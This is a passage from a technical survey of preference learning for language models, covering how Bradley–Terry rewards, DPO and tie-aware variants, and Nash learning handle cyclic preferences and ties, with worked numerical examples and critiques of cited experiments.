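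### The cycle example with one reward

In the cycle example, suppose judges compare every pair equally often. A and B have equal Borda scores, so their fitted rewards are equal and can both be set to zero. C wins 80% of its comparisons with A and 40% with B, an average of 60%. C must therefore have a 60% chance of beating a response with a reward of zero, so C's reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

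| Preference | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The fitted model treats A and B as equally good, although 70% of judges prefer A to B. It puts C first, although 60% prefer B to C. Cyclic data can therefore give two responses equal rewards even when the comparisons contain no tie of any kind between them. The fitted probabilities that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A are each 0.2 too low. The errors are equal because the model matches each response's average win rate, so if it underrates a response against one rival, it must overrate it by the same amount against the other.

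The model fits poorly even at its minimum loss. Its average loss is 0.680, compared with 0.693 for equal rewards and 0.595 for a model that knows the exact probabilities, so it achieves only about 14% of the possible improvement. In a perfectly balanced cycle it would achieve none, since all three rewards would be equal.

With β = 1 and the uniform reference, the second step gives C a probability of 0.429. Win-rate maximisation gave almost the same policy at β = 0.25, as expected from the factor of four. As before, the penalty selects a single policy, but that policy does not reflect the majority preference for B over C.

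The order also depends on how often judges compare each pair. If they compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, A's reward rises to about 0.7 above B's. This is equivalent to drawing A and B ten times as often as C, and the order follows the Borda scores for that distribution. With three responses, any set of pair frequencies is equivalent to drawing the responses from some distribution. With four or more, there may be no such distribution, and the order may then not follow Borda scores.

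### Broad approval against majority support

Even without a cycle, the fitted reward can rank another response above the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the earlier example without a cycle, 60% preferred A to B, 60% preferred A to C and 90% preferred B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, but a reward fitted to uniform comparisons ranks B first. This can happen even when A also has the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a population with exactly these preferences in which 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A's average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C.

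An example from Liu and colleagues is more favourable to Borda. Two labellers rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, and three labellers rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But response 1 gets the highest fitted reward, because all five labellers prefer it to response 2, while two rank response 3 last. A developer who wants an answer that few people strongly dislike might reasonably choose response 1. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over ones backed by a narrower majority, and report the classic criticism that this can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

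Some developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then orders responses by the number of majority contests they win, a voting rule named after A. H. Copeland. In the example with 60%, 60% and 90%, this puts A first, but A now wins every comparison, so its reward has no finite value. If no pair is evenly split, the fit to majority labels is finite only when a cycle passes through all the responses. In the cycle example, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward and C no longer ranks first.

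### Paraphrases and limited features

Borda scores also change when the data contain several versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues call these clones and argue that they are common in language-model data because sampled responses often differ only in wording. Suppose the cycle example contains three paraphrases of B that judges find equally good, and judges compare all five responses equally often. A's score rises to 0.56, C's falls to 0.50, and each version of B scores 0.48. A now ranks first because it beats B and the data contain more versions of B. The judges' preferences among A, B and C haven't changed, so the number of tied responses can determine how the reward ranks the responses in a cycle.

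Merging exact duplicates is easy, but merging near-duplicates requires deciding which answers count as the same. In a reward model, this depends on the internal features, because two responses with identical features must get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish responses that judges treat differently. The other remains because no single reward fits the preferences among the responses that the features do distinguish.

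The second part is zero only if the log-odds of preference add to zero around every loop, as reward differences do. In the cycle example, the log-odds add to 2.64. This condition is stricter than having no cycle. The preferences of 60%, 60% and 90% above contain no cycle, but their log-odds add to 2.20 around the loop, so no Bradley–Terry reward fits them exactly either.

Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles. In their experiments, which include data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward, extra features could not raise the lowest possible total, since the reward need not depend on them. The intermediate optimum must therefore come from finite data or restrictions on the reward, so it is weak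 evidence that developers should leave out features that expose cycles.

Limited features can also make a reward violate a preference everyone shares. In an example from Hollender and Kraiczy, a single judge cares mostly about feature 2 and a little about feature 1. Response a scores far higher than b on feature 1 and the same on feature 2. Response c scores slightly lower than b on feature 1 and slightly higher on feature 2, so the judge prefers c to b. If the fitted weights have a fixed total size, the loss is lowest when nearly all of the weight is on feature 1, because this clearly separates a from b and c. The fitted reward then ranks b above c, contrary to the judge's preference.

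Disagreement among several judges can limit the weights in a similar way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitted rewards can violate unanimous preferences even when they are polynomials of any fixed degree, or small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded weights. The Borda result rules this out when rewards are unrestricted and the judges are consistent, because a response that everyone prefers to another must have the higher Borda score. The violations therefore come from the limits on the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest avoiding them by choosing the comparisons more evenly, and prove that this works for linear rewards under idealised conditions.

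### When some reward can represent the majority

The failures above raise the more basic question of whether any reward could have ordered the responses correctly. Liu and colleagues say that a reward captures a set of preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. This requirement is weak because it ignores the size of the majority. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

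No reward can fit a cycle of majority preferences, because it would have to decrease at every step around the cycle and still return to its starting value. Conversely, if there are no cycles and no evenly split pairs, the responses can be ordered so that a majority prefers each one to all those after it. Any reward that decreases along this order fits the comparisons.

Liu and colleagues assume that no pair is evenly split, but under their definition the result holds without this assumption. If there is no cycle, the responses can still be ordered so that no majority prefers a later one to an earlier one, and assigning decreasing rewards in that order works as before. Their proof needs the assumption because it reduces every cycle to a cycle of three, and this reduction can fail when there are ties.

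Ties matter if the definition also requires two responses to have equal rewards when judges split evenly between them. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B and between B and C, while a majority prefers A to C. There is no cycle, but the two ties would force A and C to have equal rewards, which contradicts the majority preference for A. Under this stricter definition, a reward exists only if the relation "at least half prefer" is transitive.

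In the tie example, rewards such as 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and the third answer satisfy both definitions, while 2, 1 and 0 satisfy only the weaker one. Without a penalty, every mixture of A and B is optimal under the first set of rewards, but the only optimal policy under the second is to always answer A. A reward can therefore match every majority preference and still add a preference that the judges do not have.

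The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bradley–Terry fitting will find a suitable reward. One exists for the preferences of 60%, 60% and 90% because they contain no cycle, but the fit to uniform comparisons wrongly puts B above A. Whether training finds the correct order depends on the fitting method and the data.

### How likely a cycle is

Liu and colleagues also estimate how often cycles occur when several labellers each rank n responses at random under the Luce model. In this model, every response has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then keeps picking from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. Labellers do this independently with the same weights. If there are at least three labellers and the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least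 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 as n grows. The number of labellers is fixed in this result, although Dong and colleagues cite it as if that number were growing.

In the proof for equal weights, the cycles come from groups of three responses. With three labellers, any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Separate groups of three are independent, so the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%, among 30 responses and above 99% among 300. The true probabilities are higher because these figures count only separate groups. If groups can overlap, 30 responses contain 4,060 groups of three, about 226 of which form cycles on average.

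Four labellers cannot produce a cycle of three with strict majorities. Each step would need three of the four votes, or nine in total, but each labeller's ranking agrees with at most two steps, which gives at most eight. The researchers therefore use a cycle of four, with the rankings 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. Each step of the cycle (1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 4 and 4 over 1) gets three votes, while responses 1 and 3 tie, as do 2 and 4. These are the same majorities and ties as in the earlier four-response example, so consistent labellers can produce a cycle that contains no cycle of three.

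How far this result applies to real preferences depends on whether the labellers are the whole population of interest or a sample from a larger one. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random labeller prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights, so the larger population's preference probabilities contain no cycles. When all the weights are equal, that population splits evenly on every pair.

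Under this model, a small panel's majorities can form cycles because its votes are a noisy sample. If one response has 1.5 times the weight of another, 60% of the population prefers it, but a panel of three will favour the less popular response 35% of the time. A panel of 101 will do so about 2% of the time. For a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, the probability of a cycle goes to zero as the panel grows. If the panel is fixed and the number of responses grows, the limits on the weights force many responses to be nearly equal in quality, which makes cycles from noise more likely.

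The model is also unrealistic in ways that could raise or lower the number of cycles. It leaves out lasting groups of people with different values, and such groups could produce cycles that persist in the population. It also limits how much worse one response can be than another, while real samples may include answers that nearly everyone rejects. Cycles become less likely as the weights become more unequal. With weights of 10, 10 and 1, three labellers produce a cycle about 0.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for equal weights.

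Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be unrealistic and that labellers usually rank only a few responses. They also sampled the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the samples were cyclic. That figure depends on their sampling method and does not estimate how often people's preferences over chatbot answers form cycles. Their results support the claim that small panels comparing many similar answers will often produce cycles, but are much weaker evidence that a large population has preferences no reward can represent.

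### What DPO inherits

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two steps into one. It relies on the formula for the best penalised policy, which can be solved for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / reference probability of y) + a constant

The difference between two rewards is then β times the shift, the change in the log-odds of one response against the other relative to the reference. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

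DPO loss = the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−β · shift of the winner over the loser))

The developer minimises this loss over policies without fitting a separate reward. If the policy can take any form and the data cover every response, DPO has the same solution as the two-step route. In the cycle example, it leaves A and B equally likely and raises C's probability to 0.429 at β = 1 and 0.717 at β = 0.25. More generally, the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability follows its Borda score, under the same conditions as before. Dong and colleagues also extend their analysis of cycles and features to DPO.

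Ford's condition applies here too, and when it holds, the best policy is unique because the constant in the rewards cancels when the probabilities are normalised. When one response wins every comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the shift between them grows, so no policy that gives both responses a positive probability minimises it. The value of β changes how quickly the loss falls but does not limit the shift. The KL penalty that justified the formula therefore no longer keeps the policy near the reference.

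In the tie example, C's probability goes to zero at any β, which is not a serious problem if C really is always worse. What happens to A and B depends on how their tie is recorded. If it counts as half a win for each, they stay in the reference ratio of one to three. If the data contain a single forced choice between them, the loss pushes the policy towards always giving whichever one the annotator happened to pick. IPO would also shift the odds in that case, but only to a finite target.

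The two-step route has the same problem if developers fit the reward exactly, but a separate reward model lets them penalise large rewards before they train the policy. With DPO, they have to limit the policy itself, for example by stopping training early. Like the IPO loss, the DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the compared responses' probabilities, so the winner's probability can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster.

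A few ties make the solution finite, but it can still be extreme. If a tie counts as half a win, nine wins and one tie give DPO a target log-odds shift of 2.94/β. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about 6 trillion. IPO's average target for the same comparisons and β multiplies the odds by about 90.

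## Training on data that record ties

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so a developer who trains with it has to count a recorded tie as half a win for each response, count it as a win for one of them, or discard it. Some other statistical models treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. Researchers have recently adapted two of these models, both more than fifty years old, to train language models.

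### Models with three outcomes

Let a and b be the exponentials of the rewards of y and y′, so that Bradley–Terry gives y a probability of a/(a + b) of winning. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed

probability that y wins = a / (a + νb)

probability of a tie = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(b + νa))

where ν is at least 1. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 can be written as

probability that y wins = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

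probability of a tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

where ν is at least 0. A larger ν makes ties more common, and the smallest allowed value gives Bradley–Terry. When the rewards are equal, the tie probability is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model and ν/(ν + 2) in Davidson's. It is therefore one third at ν = 2 in the first and at ν = 1 in the second, which makes a win, a loss and a tie equally likely.

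*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each model. Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive very small differences and declare a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, log ν. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to stay at a/b, as in Bradley–Terry, and made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

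Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in the first model and ν = 2 in the second. (They write 2ν where the formula above has ν, so their value of ν for Davidson's model is 1.) At these settings, the two models differ most when one response is much better than the other.

| Reward gap | Tie probability, Rao–Kupper | Tie probability, Davidson |
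|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Both models still give each response a single reward, so neither can represent a cycle. They also lose some of the information in tie labels. These labels could distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly divided, but with the same ν for all pairs, both models fit a reward gap of zero to either population and predict the same tie rate.

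### How a tie enters the DPO loss

Chen and colleagues replace Bradley–Terry with each of these models in DPO. Let d be β times the shift of y over y′, which takes the place of the reward gap, and let α = log ν. The loss for their Rao–Kupper version, DPO-RK, is

loss for a win by y = log(1 + exp(α − d))

loss for a tie = log(1 + exp(α − d)) + log(1 + exp(α + d)) − a constant

Apart from a constant, the loss for a tie is the sum of the losses for a win by y and a win by y′. It is lowest at d = 0, where the policy and the reference give the same odds of y over y′.

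For the Davidson version, DPO-D, the loss simplifies when equal answers tie half the time:

loss for a win by y = 2 · log(1 + exp(−d/2))

loss for a tie = log(1 + exp(−d/2)) + log(1 + exp(d/2)) − a constant

Apart from the constant, this is twice the ordinary DPO loss, computed with half credit for ties and half the value of β. At this setting, DPO-D is therefore the same method as ordinary DPO with half credit, and a developer could get the same effect without a three-outcome model. Any advantage DPO-D has over DPO with forced winners comes from recording the ties as ties.

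The gradient of the loss determines how strongly one comparison changes the policy. If a developer labels one of two tied answers the winner, ordinary DPO always pushes d in that answer's favour, with a strength of 0.5 when d is zero. If the developer labels the pair a tie, DPO-RK and DPO-D have zero gradient at d = 0 and otherwise pull d back towards zero. At d = 1, the pull is 0.37 for DPO-RK and 0.12 for DPO-D, so DPO-RK keeps the policy closer to the reference model's odds with the same tie labels.

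### Near-ties in translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues used pairs of similar quality as ties because they lacked "no preference" labels from annotators. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, an open language model, and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear preference pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English.

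For summarisation, they first trained Pythia-2.8B with ordinary DPO on a dataset of paired summaries. Then, for each prompt, they labelled the pair with the smallest reward gap under that model as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

The experiments compared the new losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D, with ordinary DPO trained either on clear pairs alone or on all pairs. In the second case, the slightly higher-scoring response in each tied pair was labelled the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance at nearly every level of KL divergence. Training DPO-RK and DPO-D on all pairs, with ties labelled as ties, gave about the same best performance as DPO on clear pairs, but with a smaller divergence from the reference model.

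The models trained with tie labels were also better at recognising ties. The researchers applied the Rao–Kupper formulas to the rewards of ordinary DPO, trained on clear pairs, to classify new translation pairs. With β = 0.1, it classified 87% of clear pairs and 33% of tied pairs correctly, compared with 75% and 72% for DPO-RK. The standard deviation of the reward gaps on tied pairs was 13.2 for ordinary DPO and 1.3 for DPO-RK. Ordinary DPO had learned strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality, even though its training data contained no such pairs.

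This is good evidence that tie labels improve estimates of which answers are equal, but the test was easier than most real comparisons because it left out pairs with intermediate quality gaps. From 32 translations, it used only the pairs with the largest gap as clear pairs and those with the smallest gap as ties.

### TODO and the effect of a margin

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization), derive the same loss as DPO-RK but use a smaller threshold, α = 0.5. This threshold corresponds to ν = 1.65, so two equally good answers tie 24% of the time and each wins 38% of the time. Under this model, a tie is never the most likely outcome, even between identical answers.

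They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, two open models, on sets of 20,000 answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on several qualities. Pairs with equal overall scores counted as ties and made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each set. They also trained Mistral on votes from Chatbot Arena users. The table shows their results for Mistral with a tie share of 20% for UltraFeedback and 17% for Chatbot Arena.

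| Training data and measure | DPO, no ties | DPO, with ties | TODO, no ties | TODO, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, accuracy on new pairs (%) | 76.40 | 75.00 | 77.20 | 76.40 |
| Chatbot Arena, accuracy on new pairs (%) | 77.47 | 76.33 | 76.80 | 78.47 |
| UltraFeedback, average of six knowledge and reasoning tests (%) | 66.24 | 70.78 | 71.02 | 71.17 |
| UltraFeedback, conversation score out of 10 | 6.46 | 6.20 | 6.74 | 6.41 |

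TODO does better than DPO in every row when the data include ties. Comparing TODO with and without ties tests whether the tie labels themselves help. With ties, its accuracy rises on Chatbot Arena but falls on UltraFeedback, its average on the six tests barely changes, and its conversation score falls. In a separate set of runs on UltraFeedback, the conversation score rises from 5.85 to 5.96. With 1,500 test pairs, as in the UltraFeedback test, the standard error of an accuracy is about 1.1 percentage points, so the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

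The results for Llama 3 are similarly mixed. TODO's conversation score peaked at 6.91 with 20% ties, but with 30% it was 6.69, slightly below DPO's 6.71. Its best average on the six tests was 71.13, compared with 71.06 for the model before preference training.

TODO also beats DPO in three of the four rows when the data contain no ties. Its loss is then ordinary DPO with a margin, because the winner's reward must exceed the loser's by more than α for the loss to fall below log 2. If A wins nine of ten comparisons and B wins the other, Bradley–Terry fits a reward gap of 2.20, while TODO's model fits 2.63, because it gives ties some probability, so their absence suggests that the responses are further apart. Part of TODO's advantage therefore comes from the margin. SimPO, another variant of DPO with a margin, had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of any method Guo and colleagues tested on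 data without ties, at 77.80%.

Every UltraFeedback set had 20,000 pairs, so adding ties meant removing clear preferences. The results are relevant to choosing which pairs to collect on a fixed budget, but they do not show what happens when a developer keeps ties that would otherwise be discarded. Chen and colleagues did add ties to an unchanged set of clear pairs in their translation experiments.

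### What dropping ties changes

Developers commonly discard ties and near-ties. Chen and colleagues cite two examples. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO, and Qwen2's developers paired only the responses their reward model scored highest and lowest.

Suppose a share w of judges prefer A to B, a share l prefer B to A, and a share t declare a tie. The two ways of counting give

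half credit: P(A ≻ B) = w + t/2, with a margin of w − l

ties dropped: P(A ≻ B) = w / (w + l), with a margin of (w − l) / (1 − t)

If 80% of judges call a tie and 20% prefer A, A's preference probability is 0.6 when each tie counts as half a win and 1.0 when ties are dropped. It would also be 1.0 if every judge preferred A.

Dropping ties divides the margin by a positive number, so it cannot change which response is ahead or break an even split. Condorcet cycles and Condorcet winners therefore stay the same, if a "majority" means that more judges prefer one response than the other. The exception is a pair that every judge rates as a tie, which has no comparisons left. In the tie example, A and B would each win every remaining comparison, so each could look like a Condorcet winner.

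If all pairs have the same tie rate t, dropping ties multiplies every margin by 1/(1 − t). This leaves the ranking by average score unchanged and has the same effect on the penalised optimum as multiplying β by 1 − t. If tie rates differ between pairs, dropping ties can also change the ranking.

Suppose that in the cycle example, the preference of 0.6 for B over C comes from 20% of judges who prefer B and 80% who tie, while nobody ties on the other two pairs. The result depends on when the developer drops the ties. The developer can delete the tied comparisons and train on the rest with IPO, or estimate each pair's preference probability from the decisive judgments and then maximise the penalised win rate against the uniform policy. The table shows the best policies at β = 0.25.

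| Treatment of ties | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.427 |
| Delete tied comparisons, then train with IPO | 0.272 | 0.217 | 0.511 |
| Estimate each probability from decisive judgments | 0.279 | 0.476 | 0.244 |

The first way of dropping ties moves B down, and the second moves it up. The first doesn't change B's surplus of wins over C, but it leaves only a fifth of their comparisons. The deleted ties had kept B's probability close to C's. Without them, the other two pairs have more influence, and in those pairs B loses to A while C beats A. With the second, B appears to beat C every time, so its average score rises from 0.467 to 0.6, which puts it in first place.

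The change is also large when two policies compete without a penalty. The Nash equilibrium, which the next section explains, gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 when ties count as half a win, and 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5 when preference probabilities are estimated from decisive judgments alone.

Whether dropping ties distorts the rewards depends on why judges declare them. If judges follow Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is still a/b, so the decisive judgments fit Bradley–Terry with the original rewards, and a large dataset would recover those rewards without the ties. If judges follow the Rao–Kupper model, the decisive judgments exaggerate the gaps between rewards. With ν = 3, a true gap of 1 would be estimated as about 1.47.

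Dropping ties mainly loses evidence about how close two responses are. It loses little evidence about which is better, because the surplus of wins over losses stays the same. Forcing judges to choose adds noise. Suppose judges call a tie half the time and otherwise split evenly between responses A and B. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate after 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.035. If the judges who would have called a tie pick at random, the standard error rises to 0.05, and reducing it to 0.035 takes 200 comparisons. Recording ties can therefore make preference estimates much more precise, whichever training loss the developer uses.

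### Testing whether reward models recognise equal answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of ties. The test has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every correct answer should have a higher reward than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers. A model that gives "red" a reward of 5, "green" 1 and "banana" 0.5 meets the first condition but not the second, because the gap between "green" and "banana" is only 0.5, while the gap between "red" and "green" is 4.

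Reward models can do well on this test without tie labels. Malik and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. Their model based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3 out of 100, close to the highest score among the benchmark's overall leaders in 2025, which was 90.6. The choice of binary training data made a large difference to how well a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B treated equal answers. It scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both.

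Scores on the ties test were less closely related to performance on other tasks than the benchmark's overall scores were. Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because the other tasks do not require the same skill. Some evaluations leave the test out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which evaluates AI judges on RewardBench 2, does so because the ties test does not fit the format of the other tests, in which one response out of four is correct.

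A reward model can also score highly without leading to varied answers. If "red" has a reward of 5.0, "green" 4.9 and "banana" 0, the model meets both conditions. But a policy that maximises this reward will always answer "red" if there is no KL penalty, and almost always if the penalty is very small.

With perfect estimates, two tied answers would have exactly equal rewards, and every mixture of them would be optimal without a penalty, as in the tie example. Correcting small errors can therefore turn a unique best policy into many. Tie labels show that two answers are equal, but something else has to determine which one to give, such as the reference policy when there is a KL penalty.

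### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a more flexible preference model that can represent cycles. They split the log-odds of each preference into two parts:

log-odds of y over y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic part

Here r(y) is the average log-odds of y against responses drawn from a comparison distribution, and the cyclic part is the remainder. For each response, the cyclic part averages to zero over opponents drawn from that distribution, which makes the split unique. If there were two such splits, averaging over opponents would remove both cyclic parts and leave rewards that differ only by a constant.

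In the cycle example with uniform comparisons, the rewards are −0.18 for A, −0.15 for B and 0.33 for C.

| Preference | Log-odds | Difference in rewards | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The rewards average log-odds instead of probabilities, so they put B slightly above A even though the two have equal Borda scores. The order depends on the comparison distribution. If A makes up half the comparison responses and B and C a quarter each, A moves above B.

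The split can also represent results that no single reward can fit, such as A beating B, B beating C, and A and C tying. If the first two preferences each have log-odds of 1, A's reward is 0.67 higher than C's, and the cyclic part cancels this difference. A preference probability of one half therefore does not imply equal rewards under this model.

Huang and colleagues train a language model to produce a reward and a vector for each response. A formula combines two responses' vectors into the cyclic part of the preference between them, which changes sign when the responses swap places. An earlier method, the General Preference Model, uses only the vectors. With two-dimensional vectors, it cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of the cycle. Each response then has a direction on a circle and beats only those within the next half-turn, but the members of a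 cycle cannot all fit within a half-turn. Adding a reward solves this because the response that beats the whole cycle can have a high reward.

They trained their model on 80,000 pairs, each with a winner and a loser and none labeled as a tie. On the ties part of RewardBench 2, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.51%, against 73.53% for both Bradley–Terry and the best General Preference Model. With the smaller Gemma 2B, the scores were 39.22% for their model, 37.25% for Bradley–Terry and 38.24% for the best General Preference Model.

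These results are too close to show that modelling cycles helps with ties, although Huang and colleagues say they confirm the model's ability to handle ties. With 102 prompts, each prompt accounts for 0.98 percentage points, so their model leads the strongest alternative by one prompt in each case. Removing a constraint on vector length raised the Llama score by another prompt, to 75.49%, even though the constraint was part of their design for keeping the two parts separate.

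The learned parts also differ from those in the theorem. The cyclic part contains no ranking information only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector part may therefore capture some of the ranking.

An exact split into reward and cyclic parts would be a unique description of the preferences, but it would not determine what a policy should choose. If the tie example has a reward gap of 5, its cyclic part is zero and A and B have equal rewards, so the split gives no basis for choosing between them. In the cycle example, maximising the reward part alone leads to C, as does an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Huang and colleagues instead train the policy against its own earlier versions, giving the reward part more weight at first, and aim for a Nash equilibrium of the full preferences.

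## Two models competing without a penalty

The best reply to one opponent can do badly against another. In the cycle example, always answering C wins 56.7% of contests against the uniform policy but only 40% against a model that always answers B. A developer can avoid this by judging each policy on its worst result against any opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed this training objective for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They first train a preference model to predict which of two responses judges prefer, without giving either one a reward. They then look for the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. In practice they add a KL penalty, which the next section covers, but the effects of ties and cycles are easier to see without it.

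### The game and its other names

The objective is

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of (win rate of π against π′)

Two players choose policies, one π and the other π′, and each player's payoff is its own policy's win rate against the other. A tie counts as half a win for each, so the two win rates add to one and one player's gain is the other's loss. The algebra is simpler with margins. Let M(y, y′) be the margin of y over y′. The margin of π against π′ is the average of M over the responses the two policies give. It equals twice π's win rate minus one, so a win rate of one half corresponds to a margin of zero.

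A policy solves the game if no opponent has a positive margin against it. Only opponents that always give a single response need checking, because the margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts. The condition is therefore

the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) · M(y, y′) ≥ 0, for every response y′

These are linear inequalities, which standard software can solve when the list of responses is short.

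Germain Kreweras proposed this solution in 1965 as a way to choose a winner at random when majorities form a cycle, and Peter Fishburn analysed it in detail in 1984. Voting theorists now call it a maximal lottery. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that Nash learning without a KL limit is the same rule. Researchers who study learning from repeated duels call the solution a von Neumann winner. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare AI agents, and treats every agent with a positive probability as one of the winners.

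### Why a solution always exists

The proof uses John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies to games in which each player has finitely many choices, may randomise among them, and gains exactly what the other loses. In such a game, the highest margin the first player can guarantee, v, is also the lowest margin to which the second player can limit the first.

Either player can make the margin zero by copying the other. The first player therefore cannot guarantee more than zero, so v ≤ 0, and the second player cannot hold the first below zero, so v ≥ 0. Hence v = 0, and some policy guarantees a margin of at least zero, or a win rate of at least one half, against every opponent.

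The argument does not require transitive preferences, but it does require a finite set of responses. In the earlier example, judges always prefer the longer answer and length has no limit. For every policy, there is some length that its answers rarely exceed. An opponent whose answers are always longer than that wins nearly every contest, so no policy can guarantee a positive win rate.

There may be several maximal lotteries. Two models with different maximal lotteries score exactly one half against each other, and any mixture of maximal lotteries is also a maximal lottery.

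### Solving the cycle example

No single response solves the cycle example. A wins only 20% of contests against C, B wins 30% against A, and C wins 40% against B, so the best guarantee from a single response is 0.4. For a policy that gives the three responses with probabilities a, b and c, the conditions are

against A: 0.6c − 0.4b ≥ 0

against B: 0.4a − 0.2c ≥ 0

against C: 0.2b − 0.6a ≥ 0

The third condition requires b to be at least 3a, and the first requires c to be at least two-thirds of b, so c must be at least 2a. But the second condition requires c to be at most 2a. All three must therefore hold with equality, which gives b = 3a and c = 2a. The only solution is A with probability 1/6, B with 1/2 and C with 1/3.

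In any cycle of three without ties, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has the highest probability here because C beats A by the widest margin, and only B's narrow advantage over C can offset A's losses to C. Maximising win rate against the uniform reference and fitting a Bradley–Terry reward both favoured C.

This policy wins exactly half its contests against every opponent, including the uniform reference, which C alone beats 56.7% of the time. The developer therefore gives up any advantage over a weak opponent in exchange for the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a user may receive B, which 70% of judges would rank below A.

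### Why ties need half credit

If ties earn no credit, the two win rates add to less than one whenever the models can tie. One model's win rate can then fall without the other's rising, and copying the opponent does not guarantee a win rate of one half.

In the tie example, no response beats A, so every policy has a win rate of zero against an opponent that always answers A. All policies therefore have the same worst case, and the objective cannot distinguish always answering A from always answering C, which every judge considers worse. If each player instead maximises its own win rate, it is an equilibrium for one model to always answer C and the other to always answer A. The model answering C scores zero, but switching to A or B would only replace its losses with ties, which also score zero. If ties counted as half a win, the switch would raise its score to 0.5.

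The rule for scoring ties matters even if different responses never tie, because the two models can give the same response. In the cycle example, giving no credit for identical responses changes the policy with the best worst-case win rate from probabilities of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33 to about 0.32, 0.43 and 0.24. The new policy guarantees a win rate of only 0.32. The opponent that holds it to that rate uses different probabilities, 0.23, 0.34 and 0.42, so the two models no longer face the same problem.

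### Ties that leave many solutions

In the tie example with half credit, a policy's margin against A is minus the probability that it gives C, so a solution must never give C. Every mixture of A and B is a solution, so the game has infinitely many, including always giving A and always giving B. The reference policy's preference for B has no effect because the objective does not include the reference policy.

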